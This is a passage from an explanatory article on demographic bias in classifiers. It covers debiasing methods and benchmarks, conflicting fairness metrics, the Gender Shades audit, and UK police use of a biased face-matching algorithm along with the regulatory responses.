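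On the waterbirds benchmark, last-layer retraining did at least as well as group-robust training. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracy of 92.9% for last-layer retraining and 90.6% for the group-robust objective, and average accuracy of 94.2% and 91.8%. But retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the real feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe conditions in which a spurious feature almost stops that learning, and no choice of final weights can then recover what is missing.

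### When group labels are missing or guessed

All the methods in the last section require group labels for at least a small part of the data. Most datasets don't include these labels, and the law may restrict collecting them.

Some methods try to identify the disadvantaged examples without group labels. Just Train Twice, from 2021, trains one model normally and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, which often include exceptions to a spurious correlation. Sarridis and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds benchmark as 86.7%, about 4 points below group-robust training with group labels. Developers usually still need some group-labelled examples to choose its settings. The method is also risky when annotators have mislabelled one group's texts. If the first model classifies such a text correctly, its answer counts as an error, and the second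 round of training gives the faulty label more weight.

The alternative is to have a classifier guess the groups. Even fairly accurate guesses can hide much of a gap when one group is small. Suppose a system is to be checked on 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| System's true error rate | 4% | 10% |
| People guessed to be in this group, if 90% of guesses are right | 820 | 180 |
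| Of these, people really in the group | 810 | 90 |
| Error rate that the check would find | 4.1% | 7.0% |

The true gap is 6 points, but the measured gap is 2.9 because half of the people assigned to group B belong to group A. If a repair gave extra weight to "group B", half of that weight would go to people in group A, the majority.

This calculation assumes that the tool guessing the groups makes errors independently of the system being checked. Two classifiers that both rely on hair length could easily make the same errors. Suppose a gender classifier labels 200 of 1,000 women as men, and the guessing tool also labels 150 of those 200 as men. The check then counts those 150 as correctly classified men, finds 50 errors among the remaining 850 women, and reports an error rate of 5.9% for women instead of 20%.

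*Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that more reliable guesses of people's demographic attributes make fairness estimates less biased and reduce their random variation. The paper builds a better model for making these guesses on top of existing face-recognition networks. That helps, but an audit that relies on these guesses can't be more trustworthy than the model that makes them, and no model can determine self-identified gender or ethnicity from a face.

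### Several shortcuts at once

Researchers developed most of these methods on data with one known spurious feature. When there are two, suppressing one may lead the model to rely more on the other, because the other still lowers the training loss. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem.

They studied it with UrbanCars, artificial pictures in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Both the background and an object beside the car match the type of car in 95% of cases. Sarridis and colleagues list how far accuracy drops when the background, the object or both are misleading. The last column subtracts the combined drop from the ordinary accuracy:

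| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, background | Drop, object | Drop, both | Accuracy when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 | 29.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 | 34.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 44.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 | 55.8% |
| Group-robust training | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 75.2% |
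| BAdd | 91.0% | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 87.1% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 90.8% |

A method that relies less on one misleading cue can rely more on another. Of two methods that don't use group labels, Learning from Failure relies less on the background than DebiAN does, but more on the object. Last-layer retraining loses 7 to 11 points of accuracy when either the background or the object is misleading and 45 when both are, so a test with only one misleading cue would have missed the worst failures.

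Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, does best when both cues are misleading. It alters the training images in a different way for each known shortcut, which requires cutting out the objects first. Sarridis and colleagues argue that this makes the method laborious or even impossible to apply to new datasets.

Their own method, BAdd, takes the opposite approach to hiding an attribute. During training, it adds features that encode the attribute to the model's internal features *h* just before the final layer:

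$$\text{prediction} = \text{softmax}\big(W(h + b_1 + b_2 + \dots) + \rho\big),$$

where *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on encode the known spurious attributes, *W* and *ρ* belong to the final layer, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The easy examples are already correct thanks to the added features, so they have little influence on the updates, and *h* has to explain the exceptions. The developer then removes the added features and retrains the final layer on *h* alone.

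Sarridis and colleagues tested BAdd on gender classification in CelebA, where lipstick and heavy make-up are both strongly correlated with the label "female". They compared accuracy on the rare combinations, such as men with lipstick, with the average over all combinations:

| Attribute | Rare cases, ordinary training | Rare cases, BAdd | All combinations, BAdd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 91.1% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
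| Heavy make-up | 86.7% | 92.7% | 95.3% |

The remaining differences are small, but they were larger on UTKFace, another face dataset, when researchers selected the images so that age matched gender in 90% of cases. BAdd raised accuracy on images that broke this pattern from 46.5% to 73.6%, still 7 points below its average over all combinations of age and gender. BAdd also needs labels for every attribute it is meant to neutralise, or a classifier that can predict those labels.

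A developer who doesn't know the shortcuts has to find them first. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, search for them in image captions. Their program extracts phrases such as "colorful kites" or "so many people", groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates how strongly each pair of groups is correlated across the dataset. A person then decides which correlations are spurious, since a link between "teeth" and "smile", for instance, is harmless. Finally, the program changes how often training draws each image, so that the spurious feature *s* is equally common with and without the target *y*:

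$$P'(s=1 \mid y=1) = P'(s=1 \mid y=0).$$

In COCO, 92.4% of the images with kites also show people. A kite recogniser was right on 97.9% of images with people and 94.7% of those without, although the correlation between kites and people was only 0.10. A search limited to strong correlations would have missed this gap. The method needs no group labels, but it can find only features that captions mention, and few captions describe exposure or the shape of a face.

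### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a developer with complete labels and a single known shortcut has to decide what an equal result would be. Two reasonable answers can exclude each other. Suppose that a classifier finds 90% of the true positives in each of two groups and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The groups have 1,000 members each, but different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
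|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Other people flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 90% of the time in group A and half the time in group B. With *p* for the base rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{recall}}{p \cdot \text{recall} + (1-p) \cdot FPR}.$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same recall and false positive rate, and neither rate is zero, precision must differ between them. To reach 90% precision in group B with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the other 900 people, a false positive rate of 1.1% instead of 10%, so the error rates would no longer be equal. More training can shrink this conflict by reducing errors, but only a classifier with no false positives removes it. The choice between equal error rates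 and equal precision depends on whose interest counts, because an innocent person cares about the chance of being flagged, while someone who acts on the flags cares how many are right.

Fairness measures for face matching also conflict in less fundamental ways. Fime, a testing company, and its academic partners concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias (Sanon, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, October 2026). Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree* describes a comparison of 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions and advises choosing one according to the type of bias. The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires error rates for each group but doesn't prescribe a way to combine them, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026).

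The disagreements have several sources, including the choice between comparing error rates by subtraction and by division. If one group's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and another's falls from 4% to 2%, the difference between them halves but the ratio stays at 2.

With more than two groups, evaluators also have to combine the comparisons between groups into one number. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) calls this step critical and often overlooked. Suppose one system has error rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 10% in four groups, and another has 1%, 1%, 8% and 8%. The largest gap is 8 points for the first and 7 for the second, so the second looks fairer. The average gap over all pairs of groups is 4.0 points for the first and 4.7 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

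Some researchers compare accuracy using the threshold that works best for each group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly discourages this because it makes systems look fairer than they are with one threshold for everyone. In the invented matching example, thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.60 for group B would give both groups the same false match rate. With the single threshold of 0.50 that a real system would use, group B's rate is 43 times as high as group A's. A training method tested with separate thresholds can therefore appear to have closed a gap that users would still encounter.

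### Repairs that nearly closed a gap

Some of the simple repairs in earlier sections worked almost completely: leaving out the training tweets that contained "old" or "young", moving a threshold to reduce amplification in COCO, and replacing an outdated face detector in the kiosk tests. Each repair acted directly on the main cause of the measured gap, and the researchers could check it on the same data.

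The Federation of American Scientists writes that Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its gender classifier's accuracy on Black women after *Gender Shades*, and attributes this to more balanced data. This is a strong reason to try balancing where a group was badly under-represented, though outsiders could not see what else the company changed.

For face matching, the organisation used NIST's results to follow eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their algorithms. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced the ratio of false matches between groups for region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the others had mixed results. Large reductions are evidently possible, but they don't follow automatically from better overall accuracy. In March 2025, the most accurate algorithm in that comparison still falsely matched people born in West Africa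 about 17 times as often as people born in Eastern Europe.

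## Why systems with known disparities stay in use

A measured disparity can persist even when a technical fix exists, because the developer has to implement the fix, the buyer has to install it, and whoever runs the system has to choose settings that preserve its benefit.

### What a public audit changed

The *Gender Shades* auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, with the company names left out of the paper, and published the names in February 2018. On 21 August 2018, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three services again. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon was promoting its service to police, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit. Their follow-up, published in 2019, found these error rates for gender classification:

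| Service | Named in the first audit | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. No group's error rate rose. The photographs were the same, so the original gaps can't have been an unavoidable result of poor images of dark skin.

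Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because each company risked being the only one that had not responded. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, later had results similar to those of the named companies before the audit, which fits this explanation. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their services to this benchmark. They had not received the photographs, but they could have rebuilt the set from information in the published paper.

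In a later, expanded version of the study, Raji and Buolamwini warn that such a narrow audit can lead companies to improve performance only for the groups and task it covers. Gender classification improved, but NIST still found large disparities in face matching in 2019. Raji and Buolamwini also argue that equal error rates would not prevent abuse of the technology or protect privacy. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equity in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft ruled out police use until a federal law regulated it.

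The companies in this audit sold their classifiers as online services, so they could update them centrally, unlike software that a buyer runs itself.

### The UK police threshold

UK police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with the Cognitec algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory found to produce unequal false matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office had evidence of a disparity as early as 2022. That year, it tested the algorithm after an upgrade and found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Police use still grew quickly, from nearly 20,000 searches in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, according to Wilding (2026) in *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

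The Home Office then commissioned the laboratory's test. Policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that the department received draft findings of a potential bias in March 2024. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Ministers first heard of it in October.

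The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the change significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now produced little of use, and the order lasted only until the following month.

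The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the forces lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99.0% to 91.9%. If police images were as good as the test photographs and the council's change was no larger than that, nearly all the searches that stopped returning anyone had previously returned only the wrong people. But real searches often use blurred images from security cameras, which lower the scores of true matches, so the forces may also have missed many real suspects. In December 2025, neither the Home Office nor the council would disclose the threshold in use.

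A lower threshold visibly benefits the police, since every additional candidate looks like a lead. It harms the people whom the system wrongly suggests, many of whom may never find out. When the forces asked for the old setting back, they could point to the lost leads, but nobody had a comparable count of the people whom the higher threshold had protected.

The public could not comment either, because the results remained unpublished until 4 December 2025, about 21 months after the Home Office received the draft. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Four local officials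 who oversee police forces, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards, and that affected communities had not heard about failures known for some time. *Gender Shades* had put pressure on companies by publishing their names and results. The laboratory's findings could not have that effect while they were confidential.

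Police forces do not always put investigative leads ahead of concerns about accuracy and bias. Essex Police stopped using live face matching after identifying possible problems with both, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### An outdated version of the software

The police were also using old software. The version in the database, 5.5, was released in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. By the time the laboratory's report appeared, Cognitec was selling version 5.9. A company spokesperson said that several upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, and that one had replaced the component that finds faces.

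NIST's tests give this statement some support. Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. That is a large improvement, but the relative gap between groups shrank only if other groups' rates fell by a smaller proportion. Version 5.9 uses a newer algorithm than the one NIST tested, so the only description of its bias comes from the vendor.

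Police in New South Wales, Australia, used an even older product. They licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it only in 2025, without giving an official reason. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators could require contracts to limit how long a buyer may use one version. Without such a limit, NIST's results for a developer's latest algorithm may not apply to the version a buyer is using.

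### The defence of human review

The Home Office did not dispute the laboratory's findings but argued that its procedures protect people from the bias. According to its *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, a trained operator compares the photographs first, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. Police treat the result as intelligence, which can start an enquiry but can't prove anything. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches.

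Human review can reduce the number of false matches that lead to action without reducing the disparity. Suppose 1,000 searches for people in each of two groups produce 100 false candidates in the first group and 10 in the second. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of false candidates from either group, they accept an average of 5 from the first and 0.5 from the second. There are far fewer errors, but the first group still has ten times as many. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting false candidates from the group on which the software makes more mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that people can reliably correct the software's errors, because those errors occur in difficult cases and the software is often more accurate than its users.

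In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away in a town he had never visited. Wilding reports that he spent 10 hours in a cell. When he asked officers whether the suspect in the picture looked like him, they laughed at how little resemblance there was. Thames Valley Police later wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. On that account, human review failed to catch the error. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches.

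Two cases can't show how often review fails, or whether unequal false match rates caused either arrest. Police documents from November 2025 mention no wrongful arrests reported by forces after searches of the national database, but they can't show how many people officers questioned because of a false match. If forces don't record how someone became a suspect, a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

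The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings undermine the Home Office's argument, which depends on officers knowing the limits of a match and checking it.

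*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that police did not always log their searches. It cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That share is higher than the 56% recorded before the brief change of threshold, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of search.

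### The replacement algorithm

In December 2025, the Home Office expected its new Idemia algorithm to become operational in 2026. But on 4 November 2026 it announced, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, that forces could begin to adopt the algorithm from 2027. The replacement was therefore still not in general use more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

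The announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias", although the laboratory found differences between groups at some thresholds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test more accurately refers to settings without significant demographic variation. It also treats later changes to those settings as operational policy for the police to decide. If the new system returns fewer candidates than forces want, they could ask for a lower threshold again, as they did in 2024. A lower threshold is less likely to cause a large disparity with the better algorithm, but it still could.

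### Accuracy figures that hide groups

A single accuracy figure can make a disparity easy to overlook. The Home Office's summary of the Cognitec test states that, at the setting police use, the system finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. The summary gives no rates for the disparity, stating only that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly in the results "in a limited set of circumstances".

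Both statements are consistent with the test results, but the 99% figure applies only to searches for people who are in the database. The news site DIGIT reported that in searches for people who are not in it, the false positive rate ranged from 0.04% for White people to 5.5% for Black people. Someone who read only the summary could not have known that the disparity was so large.

IBM's response to *Gender Shades* shows how a choice of method can have the same effect. The company repeated the audit on its updated classifier and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only results in which the classifier was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted the more likely label for every detected face. IBM's figure is relevant to customers who discard results below 99% confidence, but not to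 those who use every label.

Small tests can also give false reassurance. After the laboratory evaluated the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023, the force cited the result as evidence that its technology was free of bias. Pete Fussey, a researcher who had studied the force's earlier trials, objected that there was too little data to support that conclusion.

### Old data and ready-made models

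Developers rarely build a training set from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists notes that academic face-recognition systems generally train on existing collections of photographs of public figures, such as MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million images of about 100,000 people. These collections draw on uncontrolled sources and are so large that their biases are hard to find or correct. A developer who reuses one avoids the work of gathering photographs, but also trains the system on the same mix of people.

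Sentiment models spread the same way, through ready-made embeddings and popular downloads such as the Twitter classifier that rated texts differently depending on the nationality of a name. Correcting the original model does not automatically correct products built on an earlier copy.

The photographs stored for face searches can also be an old dataset. A UK judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people released without charge. In 2021, the government's biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept the vast majority of custody images indefinitely, whether or not the person was convicted. Choudhury's picture was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. If police arrest members of one group more often than others, they store more photographs of that group, so its members face a higher risk of false matches even if the algorithm is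 equally accurate for everyone.

### Why demographic data is scarce

Collecting group labels, or more examples from a disadvantaged group, can conflict with privacy. IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset to address the weaknesses that the *Gender Shades* audit had found. It used photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under licences permitting reuse. Raji and Buolamwini point out that these people could not have consented to being in a face-recognition dataset.

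Asking for consent avoids this problem but costs more. Sony AI's consent-based FHIBE benchmark cost about $74 per image in total. At that price, a training set of ten million images would cost about $740 million, although the cost per image might fall at that scale.

The law can also restrict collection. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under certain exceptions, such as explicit consent. Gender and age are not on that list, so a company can usually compare error rates between women and men more easily than between ethnic groups.

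The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. The exception removes a legal obstacle, but developers still have to persuade people to state their ethnicity or religion, or else guess it.

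The same law treats face analysis and sentiment analysis differently. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, and it counts emotion recognition as high-risk only when a system infers emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices. A tool that rates the sentiment of a text is outside this category, but it may still count as high-risk if a customer uses it for a purpose such as filtering job applications.

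### Enforcement in the United States and plans in the UK

A regulator can restrict the use of a system after it has caused harm, as happened with the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, the company used face matching to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, false matches led staff to confront customers, expel some of them, and search an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing inadequate safeguards before the system went into use and higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

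The problem came from both the algorithm and how Rite Aid used it. The company placed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, trained its staff poorly and used low-quality photographs. Even if error rates had been equal across groups, more people from those communities would have passed the cameras and been falsely accused. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, which had stopped using the system three years earlier.

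In the UK, the police inspectors concluded that legislation had not kept up with the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need. Existing regulators can still intervene. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ICO audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, some on checking accuracy and reducing bias. The forces accepted all 107 at least in part.

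The government's plan of 4 November 2026 would create a specific law requiring independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race, and a legal code of practice that all forces must follow. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop it from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the functions of existing oversight roles, and that the law would also cover other public bodies. A separate code would apply to businesses, including shops that use face matching against theft.

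Compulsory testing alone would not have changed the outcome in 2024, because an independent laboratory had already tested the police algorithm and police chiefs knew the results when they returned to the lower threshold. The plan would make more difference if it required prompt publication of test results or gave the watchdog a say in the threshold.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which it will leave to the code. He also asks how the watchdog would enforce the rules on businesses, and whether it would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November 2026.
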